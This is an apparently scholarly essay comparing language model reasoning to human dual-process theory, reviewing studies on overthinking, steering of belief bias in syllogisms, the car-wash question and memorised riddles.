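If reasoning often defended bad answers or talked models out of good ones, more of it should do harm. Accuracy does seem to fall when models reason for a long time, but *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) shows that this can be a selection effect. Suppose three of four reasoning chains currently have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the chains still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

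They separated changes within chains from the effect of selection by following the same chains over time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points within the chains that kept going, but the chains that finished were disproportionately correct, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. Five other small and medium-sized models also improved within chains, and whenever accuracy among their unfinished chains fell, selection was the cause.

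These models sometimes abandon a correct answer when they keep reasoning, but such harmful overthinking is uncommon. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the smallest DeepSeek model would have answered correctly if stopped, and had it continue reasoning four times from each point. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The model kept the correct answer in all four continuations from 348 of the points, and most of the losses came from a few problems.

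They also tested whether further reasoning could correct a wrong answer. At 90 points where the model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence in which it seemed to discover a mistake and switch to a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately, the model gave the inserted answer 64.4% of the time and the correct one 32.2% of the time. When allowed to keep reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, almost as often as without the insertion.

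This is the clearest case of written reasoning correcting an answer. It also helps explain Garcia's result, since the models that copied a wrong last line were given finished solutions and had little chance to continue. Finally, it shows a limitation of interrupting a model to get its current answer, because further reasoning may be about to change that answer.

### Which tasks need the reasoning?

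One small experiment shows both patterns in the same model. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write a few lines before stating a verdict. At each token, they measured δ, the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". They counted the model as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88%) and stayed on that side until the verdict.

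When asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, the model gave its verdict around token 43 on average, but its preference was stable from around token 26. It got every one of these questions right. When asked which of two sums was larger, it gave its verdict around token 37, but its preference was typically stable by about token 6, and it was right only 84% of the time. It seems to have calculated the first answer and guessed the second almost immediately, perhaps from the size of the numbers. In both cases, it kept writing after its preference was stable.

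Some of the early commitments were to wrong answers, so δ tracks the answer the model will give rather than the correct one. Steering could shift δ without reliably changing the model's answer. A stable preference therefore predicts the answer well but may not cause it.

The effect of hints also varied by subject. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models resisted hints most on algebra problems and followed them more often on common-sense questions. In algebra, working through the problem produces a number that may contradict the hint. Common-sense questions constrain the reasoning less, so it is easier to justify the hinted option.

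These results suggest that models tend to commit to an answer early when one forward pass is enough to produce it, and to keep that answer when nothing they write forces them to reconsider it. Checking whether a suitable tool is on a list, for example, meets the first condition. Multi-step maths does not meet the first condition and usually does not meet the second. The car-wash question meets both, because an answer comes easily and the model can discuss the journey at length without mentioning where the car is.

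Reflection puzzles no longer clearly belong to either group. Recent models can solve most of them without written reasoning, as GPT-4 did when Hagendorff and colleagues told it not to explain, so there are few wrong first answers for reasoning to correct.

### Is written reasoning a Type 2 process?

Type 2 processing requires working memory, and a chain of thought serves as working memory only if the answer depends on what the model has written. The early steps of a maths solution qualify because the model could not give the answer without them, but a paragraph justifying a tool call the model was going to make anyway does not, however careful it sounds. The comparison with Type 2 processing should therefore apply only to particular stretches of reasoning on particular tasks, and researchers have to establish it by removing or changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

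Even this test can miss real deliberation, because a check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. Inserting a mistake can show whether the sentences after a commitment boundary are empty or are checks that the answer passed. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the model usually caught the mistake in its later reasoning, so not all such text is empty.

Dual-process theory can explain both reasoning that corrects a first answer, as in the default-interventionist model, and reasoning that defends it, as in Wason and Evans's original proposal. The theory is therefore hard to test unless it predicts in advance which will happen. The evidence from models suggests one such prediction, that written reasoning should correct a tempting wrong answer when the steps produce a result that plainly contradicts it, and otherwise tend to defend it.

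People do not reliably follow this rule. Many of Meyer and Frederick's participants kept "10 cents" even when they saw arithmetic that ruled it out, whereas the small DeepSeek model nearly always recovered from a wrong answer inserted into its working. But the model, unlike most of the participants, had found the right answer before the insertion. A fair comparison would require the model to start with the tempting wrong answer.

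## What does steering show about belief and logic?

Altering a model's written reasoning tests whether its answer depends on that text, and steering similarly tests whether the answer depends on the model's internal representations. Researchers who steered models on syllogisms found that representations of validity and believability overlap, and that adding the right vector can remove most of the belief bias. These results help explain the bias, but most of them are consistent with either separate processes for logic and belief or a single process that uses both.

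### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten open-weight models on 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. They call a conclusion plausible if it is true in the real world. Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies:

| Qwen2.5-32B | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
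|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 100% | 60.92% | 67.50% | 98.04% |
| After written reasoning | 98.67% | 93.10% | 86.67% | 100% |

Their content-effect score averages how much a plausible conclusion helps on valid arguments and how much an implausible one helps on invalid arguments. For the direct answers, this gives:

½ × [(100 − 60.92) + (98.04 − 67.50)] = 34.8 percentage points, or 0.348

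A model scores 0 if it ignores plausibility and 1 if it judges validity by plausibility alone. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 0.095 after written reasoning. Across the ten models, scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 after reasoning. Qwen3-32B had the smallest bias when answering directly, and reasoning did not reduce it.

A model that called every argument invalid would score 0 because the four groups count equally, unlike in the study by Poddar and colleagues. But the score doesn't show whether belief makes a model worse at logic or only more likely to say "valid". Psychologists ask the same question about response bias in people.

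Readiness to accept an argument could explain nearly all of the effect in Qwen2.5-32B. When conclusions were implausible, the model accepted 61% of valid arguments and 2% of invalid ones. When conclusions were plausible, it accepted 32.5% of invalid arguments. If belief changes only the cutoff for acceptance in a simple signal detection model, these figures imply that it should accept 97% of valid arguments with plausible conclusions. It accepted all of them, a difference small enough to be chance.

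### Vectors for validity and plausibility

To find out how the models represent validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations just before each answer. They averaged the activations for arguments that a model labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid, which gave a difference-in-means vector like the one Esakkiraja and colleagues used to steer tool calls. Bertolazzi and colleagues made a plausibility vector the same way from a separate task in which the models judged whether single statements were true.

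They then added the validity vector when a model had answered "invalid" and subtracted it when the model had answered "valid". Steering power is the share of answers that flip. It measures control over the answers rather than improvement in them, because the method pushes against correct answers as well as wrong ones. A steering power of 1 would flip every answer and reduce Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 82% to 18%.

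Both vectors had almost no power in early layers and nearly perfect power in some late ones. In the layers where both worked well, they pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular) was about 0.5 to 0.6 in the two models that Bertolazzi and colleagues examined most closely. The validity vector's similarity to vectors for two unrelated judgements, about harmful requests and about which of two categories is broader, was between −0.17 and 0.13.

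Adding the plausibility vector could also make models call arguments valid, and adding the validity vector could make them call statements true. In nine of the ten models, this flipped more than three-quarters of answers in at least one layer.

This is strong evidence that the two judgements share something, but the shared part may be close to the output. "Valid" and "true" are both words of approval with related meanings, and late layers determine a model's next word. A vector that favours "true" might favour "valid" for that reason alone. The two unrelated judgements are only a partial control, because "harmless" is less similar to "valid" than "true" is. A better control would have models answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings change between problems.

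### Does the overlap cause the bias?

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that models with more similar vectors tended to be more biased. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. Answering directly, rather than after written reasoning, was associated with an increase of 0.188, equivalent to a difference in similarity of about 0.34.

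The correlation could partly come from how the vectors were built. Arguments were grouped by the model's answers, and a biased model answers "valid" more often when the conclusion is plausible. Based on the accuracies above, about 67% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B labeled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it labeled invalid. The validity vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, so it also captures some plausibility, and it would capture more in a more biased model.

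This can't fully explain the overlap. After written reasoning, the two percentages were 53% and 49%, so the grouping had little to do with plausibility. Yet across the models, the vectors were about as similar with reasoning as without it.

That result also means the overlap is not enough to cause a large bias, since reasoning reduced the bias and left the overlap in place. One possibility is that reasoning strengthens the evidence about validity until plausibility no longer decides the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers "valid" when the sum of two signals is above 0. For a valid argument with an implausible conclusion, logic contributes +0.4 and belief −0.6, so the sum is −0.2 and the model wrongly answers "invalid". There are two ways to correct it:

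| | Logic | Belief | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Invalid |
| Suppress belief | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 | Valid |
| Strengthen logic | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | Valid |

Only the second row describes an override in the dual-process sense. When Bertolazzi and colleagues plotted Qwen2.5-32B's activations, the answers "valid" and "invalid" formed tighter groups that were farther apart after reasoning, with fewer borderline cases. This fits the third row somewhat better, but the plots cannot show whether the plausibility signal also shrank. Researchers could check by comparing its strength before and after reasoning.

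Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the bias in Qwen2.5-32B without having the model write out its reasoning. They subtracted the average activation on the truth task from the average on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to the model's activations at layer 43. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. They chose the layer based on its results, so these figures may be a little optimistic.

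Steering raised accuracy only slightly. In the same signal detection model, Qwen2.5-32B would be about 88% accurate if it used one well-placed cutoff for every argument. The steered model therefore either lost some of its ability to recognise validity or used a poor cutoff. The vector also contains every other difference between the two tasks, so it may work like a reminder to judge the argument instead of the conclusion.

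Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse validity with truth because of their training data. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments with false conclusions. If this explanation is right, the bias is a learned association between the two, and it doesn't require a separate intuitive process.

### Steering towards correct answers

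Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to steer models towards correct answers. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and trained probes on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Validity and plausibility were both easiest to read about three-quarters of the way through the layers, so they steered there. Their contrastive vector is the average activation on problems a model got right, minus the average on problems it got wrong. They added this vector to the activations at different strengths, α:

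| Model, direct answers | Best strength (α) | Accuracy without and with steering | Their content-effect score without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.2%, 73.6% | 44.0, 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 78.3%, 85.1% | 30.8, 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 85.0%, 83.3% | 8.5, 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.5 | 88.9%, 89.9% | 5.4, 1.0 |

Two of these strengths are negative, meaning the models did better when steered towards their activations on problems they had got wrong. This should not happen if the vector represents good reasoning. Valentino and colleagues found that negative strengths generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive strengths raised it on invalid ones. The vector therefore seems to control how readily a model says "valid", much like a shift in response bias.

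That could happen if most of a model's mistakes were of one kind, such as accepting invalid arguments. Subtracting the model's activations on wrong answers would then mostly remove whatever makes it output "valid".

Their content-effect score makes it hard to tell what steering fixed. It averages two kinds of accuracy gap, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. Taking the gaps as absolute values, two very different imaginary models get the same score:

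| Imaginary model | Score of Bertolazzi and colleagues (maximum 1) | Score of Valentino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "invalid" | 0 | 50 |
| Answers "valid" whenever the conclusion is plausible | 1 | 50 |

Belief has no effect on the first model's answers and is the only influence on the second's. Llama 3.2 1B started with a score of 44, so steering might have reduced its belief bias or offset a general preference for one answer.

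If steering improved logical reasoning in general, it should also have helped on other logic problems. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points for Llama 3.2 1B and 3 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell by 10 for Gemma 2 9B. These results are weak evidence of a general improvement.

### Reading validity that a model doesn't use

No fixed strength improved the direct answers of Llama 3.2 3B, because gains on valid arguments came with losses on invalid ones. Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the direction separately for each argument. Their conditional method works as follows:

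1. Store the model's activations for training arguments, with a label for whether each one is valid.
2. For a new argument, find the stored activations that are most similar.
3. If most of them belong to valid arguments, steer towards "valid". Otherwise, steer towards "invalid".

Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. For Qwen 2.5 3B, however, it stayed at 85.3%.

The result for Llama suggests that its activations contained information about validity that it had failed to use. The hybrid model predicts this kind of evidence, since it holds that a signal for the correct answer exists even when the reasoner chooses the lure. But the decision about validity came from comparing Llama's activations with those for labelled examples, and steering then imposed that decision on Llama. The examples came from a limited set of argument forms, so the most similar activations may have belonged to arguments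 of the same form. Those arguments would have the same label even if Llama had never worked out whether the form was valid. Leaving whole forms out of the stored examples would test this.

A model may also make little use of information that a probe can read. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3 14B encoded relations between categories in a readable form, but that editing these encodings only weakly affected its word predictions. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), steering a Gemma model along a direction that researchers could read failed to control its numerical answers. A readable validity signal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a correct answer competed with belief and lost.

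In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) paired each syllogism with an abstract version, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They trained small networks to predict the abstract version's activations from those of the original, then blended the prediction into the model's activations as it reread the problem. Their score was accuracy multiplied by 1 minus the gap between belief-consistent and belief-conflict problems. The average score across six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100. Having the models write out their reasoning raised the average only to 72.0, and raised Mistral-7B's score only from 30.2 to 34.3.

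Maraia and colleagues conclude that the content effect is "a failure of control", which is close to a failed override. If they are right, removing the content should let a model reason as well as it does on abstract syllogisms, which use letters, but no better. But all six steered models were 4% to 17% more accurate, in relative terms, than the unsteered models on abstract syllogisms, so the added networks must also have helped somewhat with the logic. This is unsurprising, because training moved each activation towards abstract problems of the same validity that the model had solved, and away from problems of the opposite validity.

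The networks learned something more general than English wording. After training only on English, they raised the average score in six other widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, from 47.8 to 85.6. Steering also hurt performance on factual exam subjects more than on algebra and formal logic, as one would expect if it weakened the influence of world knowledge.

### Do belief and logic use different components?

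Steering changes a whole layer's activations, so it can't show which components carry belief and which carry logic. Kim and colleagues studied individual attention heads in GPT-2 Medium. They kept the circuit that suppresses the repeated term in "All A are B, all B are C" and replaced the output of every other head with its average. The circuit was enough to restore the model's performance when the terms were letters or when real words formed true premises, such as "all men are humans", but not when the premises were false, such as "all people are blond".

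They attribute this failure to belief-related heads that interfere with the circuit. That doesn't quite follow, because they had disabled those heads. If the heads had only pushed the model towards believable answers, disabling them should have helped. Some heads outside the circuit probably contribute to the correct answer when the premises are false.

A second experiment gives better evidence of interference. In "All pilots are people, all people are blond, therefore all pilots are", the choice between "blond" and "people" should not depend on the word "pilots". When Kim and colleagues replaced this first term in arguments with real words, the model's preference for the correct answer fell by an average of 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, though the effect varied widely. With letters, the average change was 0.00. Real words therefore bring in associations unrelated to the argument's form.

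Conflict with beliefs causes only part of the harm. Pythia-410M was right on 99% of problems with letters, but with real words it was right on 40% when the premises were true and 51% when they were false, so real words were a much bigger obstacle for this model than false premises. The heads for form and the heads for associations are different components, but both work automatically within the same forward pass, and nothing about them corresponds to the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processing.

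### Steering between quick and extended reasoning

Other researchers have used steering to change how much a model reasons. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reasoning model's shortest responses tended to begin with "To" and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Making a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model begin with "To" shortened its responses by a factor of 5.4 and kept 60% of its accuracy.

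The steering vector came from the difference between short and long responses to maths problems, and was added at every token. Steering in one direction made the reasoning shorter and more direct, while steering in the other produced more checking and backtracking. The change was gradual, with a range of styles in between. Steering toward slower reasoning raised average accuracy across models and benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, with the largest gain at a middle strength.

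Lin and colleagues call the two ends of this range System 1 and System 2, but the model writes out its steps at both ends. One kind of processing that varies in amount would also explain a gradual range at least as well as two kinds would.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that looks more like a switch. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, to find features that were more active when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Boosting one of these features only at the first token of a direct answer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on primary-school maths problems from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when told to reason. With the boost, it used 83 tokens on average, compared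 with 234 when told to reason.

The feature does not seem to track wording that merely looks like reasoning. When a prompt asked the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Next" but without calculating, the feature was less active than for an ordinary direct answer. In Qwen3-4B, suppressing 25 such features while the model reasoned cut its accuracy on the maths problems from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its responses did not get shorter. The suppression result is weaker evidence, because suppressing that many features could also damage calculation in general.

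In De Neys's hybrid model, conflict between intuitions starts deliberation. Here the researchers started it themselves by boosting the feature, on problems without lures. The feature would fit De Neys's model much more closely if it became more active on conflict items than on matched no-conflict items when the prompt asked for neither quick nor careful answers. Boosting it should then correct lured answers more often than other errors. On difficult science questions, where written reasoning didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, boosting the feature didn't help either. Boosting therefore starts a way of responding but doesn't guarantee a better answer.

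### Can steering distinguish two processes from one?

If a steering intervention that contains no information about the right answer makes a model solve problems it had failed, the model did not simply lack the ability. Boosting one feature at the first token contains no such information, since the same boost applies to every maths problem. The conditional method of Valentino and colleagues and the trained networks of Maraia and colleagues might contain it, because both use labels for validity.

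Flipping an answer is much weaker evidence about the number of processes. In the invented example with two signals, a single process adds the logic and belief signals. Raising the logic signal, weakening the belief signal or lowering the cutoff would each change "invalid" to "valid". A researcher who found a vector for each of these changes would still be steering one process. The same three vectors could have the same effects if logic and belief came from separate processes that competed for the answer.

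Under the layer mapping, the default-interventionist model predicts that belief begins to control the answer in earlier layers than logic does. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the belief and logic vectors became effective at similar layers, and Valentino and colleagues found that their probes also peaked at similar depths. These results are evidence against the prediction, but they are not decisive. Both studies looked at the last token before the answer, so they could have missed an earlier influence of belief at the tokens of the conclusion.

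The hybrid mapping predicts that researchers can steer the signal for the lure without changing the signal for the correct answer. The overlap between plausibility and validity is a problem for that prediction, since steering with either vector changes judgements of both. The debiasing vector fits the prediction better, because it greatly reduced the influence of plausibility with little change in accuracy.

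*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) suggests a stricter standard, which is that steering should change what a model reasons about as well as what it says. In one experiment that met this standard, researchers overwrote a value the model was tracking, and the model applied the next operation to the new value. An equivalent test for syllogisms would be to change the internal representation of a premise from "all" to "no" and see whether the model accepts the conclusions that follow from the new premise. If it did, that would be good evidence that the model has a logical procedure. The existing vectors for "valid" and "invalid" don't provide that evidence.

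Researchers could test for a second process by steering belief and logic together. If a single process adds up the evidence, a fixed change in the belief signal should shift the log odds of "valid" by about the same amount however strong the logic signal is. If the model instead overrides belief when it detects a conflict, the same change should have much less effect once the logic signal is strong enough to trigger the override. A small departure from additivity would prove little, because networks are not perfectly additive, but a sharp drop in the effect of belief would be hard to explain as addition.

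## Would a single process explain the errors as well?

A process that just adds up cues explains the car-wash error about as well as a failed override does and, unlike a failed override, can also explain the opposite error. The training data explains some other mistakes, including several that people rarely make.

### How much does the car matter?

Many models answer the car-wash question by recommending a walk, although the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, varied the distance to find out how the need for the car influences the answer. They gave seven open-weight models 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres and measured their preference for walking:

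s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need to bring the car governs the answer, distance should not matter for the car wash, and s should stay flat and below 0. If the need is one cue among several, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but sit lower by some amount δ:

s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) − δ

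In all seven models, the curve shifted but kept its shape. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop gave similar results.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average drop over all distances | Shortest distance at which it preferred driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 1 km |
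| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 2.5 | 10 m |

Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at 100 metres, the distance in the standard question. At 10 metres, its preference for walking to the coffee shop was just 0.9, which makes walking about 2.5 times as probable as driving. Subtracting the average drop gives:

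0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6

GPT-OSS-120B's measured score was −2.1, and a negative score means driving. It therefore gets the question right mainly because it had little bias toward walking to begin with. The need for the car had an average effect four times as large on Qwen3-4B, which still recommended walking because its score started at 26.7.

The correlations make the pattern look more regular than it is, because they would be perfect even if the car-wash curve were a flattened copy of the coffee-shop curve. In that case, the need for the car would partly cancel the effect of distance. Something like this may happen in Qwen3-8B, where the drop was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged only 4.9. The two curves might also converge because driving is the obvious answer to both questions at long distances.

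A flat curve is also a strict standard for an override. Someone who knows that the car has to be there might still feel more confident about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres. In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap shop that didn't offer the service the person needed. Five of six models chose correctly at every price, although the price still affected their preference. These results are evidence against an override that removes the lure's influence, but not against the hybrid model, in which the lure's strength always matters.

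The scores also come from the point where each model had to answer, before it could write any reasoning. If written reasoning is the Type 2 process, the curves describe only Type 1 processing.

### Obeying a requirement that isn't there

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues let ten models answer in text with their default reasoning settings. They wrote 100 everyday scenarios in which an obvious cue favours one action but an unstated requirement rules it out, and made a second version of each with a small edit that removes the requirement. In one scenario, a person has to move a couch that is too heavy to carry. The edit turns the couch into a lamp. Five people judged each version, and a scenario stayed in the set only if at least four agreed on the best action.

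Selectivity measures whether a model's choice follows the requirement:

S = P(cautious action when the requirement applies) − P(cautious action when it doesn't)

The cautious action is the one that satisfies the requirement, such as driving to the car wash. A perfect model scores 1, while a model that always drives scores 0, even though it answers correctly whenever the requirement applies.

| | Missed a real requirement | Applied an absent requirement | Selectivity |
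|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% | 0.867 |

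All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. The human raters did too, but their figures overstate their accuracy because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

Selectivity still depends partly on how readily a model chooses the cautious action in general. GPT-OSS-120B scores higher than GPT-5.4, but the simple signal detection model of belief bias implies that they distinguish the two versions about equally well. It puts the average strengths of the two versions 1.86 standard deviations apart for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.89 for GPT-5.4. On this account, the scores differ because GPT-5.4 needs less evidence to choose the cautious action.

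A failure to inhibit intuition doesn't explain why models apply requirements that a problem doesn't have. Suppose the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. Walking is then both the tempting answer and the correct one, which makes this a no-conflict item. A model that failed to override "walk" would be right. The default-interventionist account predicts few errors on such items, but these ten models erred in 12% to 39% of trials.

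A defender could reply that the words "car wash" bring driving to mind, which makes "drive" a second intuition. The hybrid model allows this. But if researchers call "walk" the lure when a model answers "walk" and "drive" the lure when it answers "drive", the explanation is circular unless they measured both associations beforehand.

Alternatively, the models may deliberate too much and find requirements that don't exist. There is some evidence for this. When Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, it applied absent requirements 31 percentage points more often, while its accuracy on real requirements hardly changed. In that case the extra checking caused the error, which is the opposite of a missing override.

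The simplest explanation is that models have learned to prefer cautious answers. This fits their similar rates of applying absent requirements, between 19% and 28% for every type. It doesn't explain the requirements they missed. On average, models missed 27% of requirements that an object be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, but no more than 8% of any other type. Either a strong pull from short distances or a failure to override it could explain those misses.

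On a separate set of prompts, average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue became weaker. Both explanations also predict this increase.

### What happens when the prompt states the requirement?

If a model already has the information that the couch is too heavy but can't suppress the tempting answer, a reminder of the weight should not help much. Li and colleagues tested this by adding a clause that stated the requirement without naming the right action. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. All ten models reached at least 95%. An irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric cover made almost no difference.

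The models could therefore usually act on the requirement once it was in the text, but they had trouble taking it into account unprompted. This is closer to Kahneman's lax monitoring than to a failure of suppression. The models also differed from the many people who kept "10 cents" after seeing arithmetic that contradicted it. A single process that weighs cues would produce the same improvement, because a stated requirement is a stronger cue than an implied one.

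Facts that only hint at the requirement help less. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model never recommended driving when given only the question. It did so 30% of the time when the prompt mentioned that the user was at home with the car in the driveway, and 85% of the time when it had to describe the situation and the task before recommending an action.

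The task the model wrote down was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers to this last prompt, and about the person in the three wrong ones. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up with Sonnet 4.6, found that the same instructions always worked by themselves, but worked at most 30% of the time inside a longer prompt that encouraged the model to commit to a conclusion first.

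Jo's experiments did not include trips where walking was the right choice, so the instructions may have made Claude more likely to recommend driving in general. The paired scenarios give some reason to suspect this. Li and colleagues gave four models a similar instruction, to break the goal into steps or resources. Selectivity rose by 4 points for DeepSeek R1, fell by 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and barely changed for the other two. Telling the models to think step by step changed selectivity by about a point at most.

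If deliberation let models override the tempting answer selectively, these prompts should have helped more. But some of the models already reasoned by default, and three of the four had little room to improve on real requirements.

### When the right answer is an improbable one

Another account starts from how language models learn, which is mainly by predicting text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that this would make them more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even in mechanical tasks where probability is irrelevant.

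GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. It decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy for probable messages and 13% for improbable ones.

GPT-4 also did worse on uncommon tasks. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. With an uncommon version of the cipher, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

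The probability account explains why the wrong answer was fluent English. A theory based on human intuition could not have predicted this mistake, because the apocalypse is not an intuitive answer.

The probability account could also make a distinct prediction about reflection puzzles. Suppose a table and a lamp cost $1,100 together and the table costs $1,000 more than the lamp. The lamp costs $50, but subtracting $1,000 from the total gives the lure, $100. If the total is $1,200 instead, the lamp costs $100 and the lure is $200. The subtraction is equally easy in both versions, so dual-process theory gives no reason to expect a difference. If 100 is a more common number than 50 or 200, the probability account predicts more lure answers in the $1,100 version.

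Training a model to reason reduces these effects but doesn't remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it generally wrote more reasoning before improbable answers. Accuracy differed much less between common and rare versions of a task than it had in earlier models, though gaps reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder.

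More recent work suggests that frequency is only part of the explanation. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that a baseline linked to word frequency favoured the wrong answer in 75% to 85% of failures by Qwen3 models. But removing the direction associated with frequency from the final activations recovered only about 1% of the failures, no more than a random edit did. In other models, it recovered 1.7% to 5.4%, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for random edits. The correct answer apparently lacked support of its own, so weakening the wrong answer was not enough.

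Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the frequency account to the car-wash question. In their theory, the prompt activates two associations, one between short distances and walking and another between car washes and cars. The odds of the wrong answer are approximately:

P(walk) / P(drive) ≈ (frequency of the distance association / frequency of the car association) × (confidence in "walk" given the first / confidence in "drive" given the second)

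The more frequent association outweighs the other in this formula because the theory assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative weight. That assumption rules out a model using the rest of the prompt to determine which association is relevant. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption fails when a model has learned how the two cues relate.

They also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the tempting option was impossible. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. The tempting cues came from a database of human word associations, so even this test of a frequency account relied partly on human intuition.

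### Famous puzzles with the trick removed

Altered versions of famous puzzles better distinguish the effects of human intuition from those of training data. If an edit makes the simple answer correct, people should find the puzzle easier, but a model that has memorised the original may still give its clever answer.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, edited 30 riddles in this way. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and there is nothing to solve. They gave both kinds to nine models, with extended reasoning off, and to 100 people:

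| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. The researchers also tested memory by showing the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. This is good evidence that memory causes many of the errors, because greater difficulty alone should have lowered accuracy on both versions.

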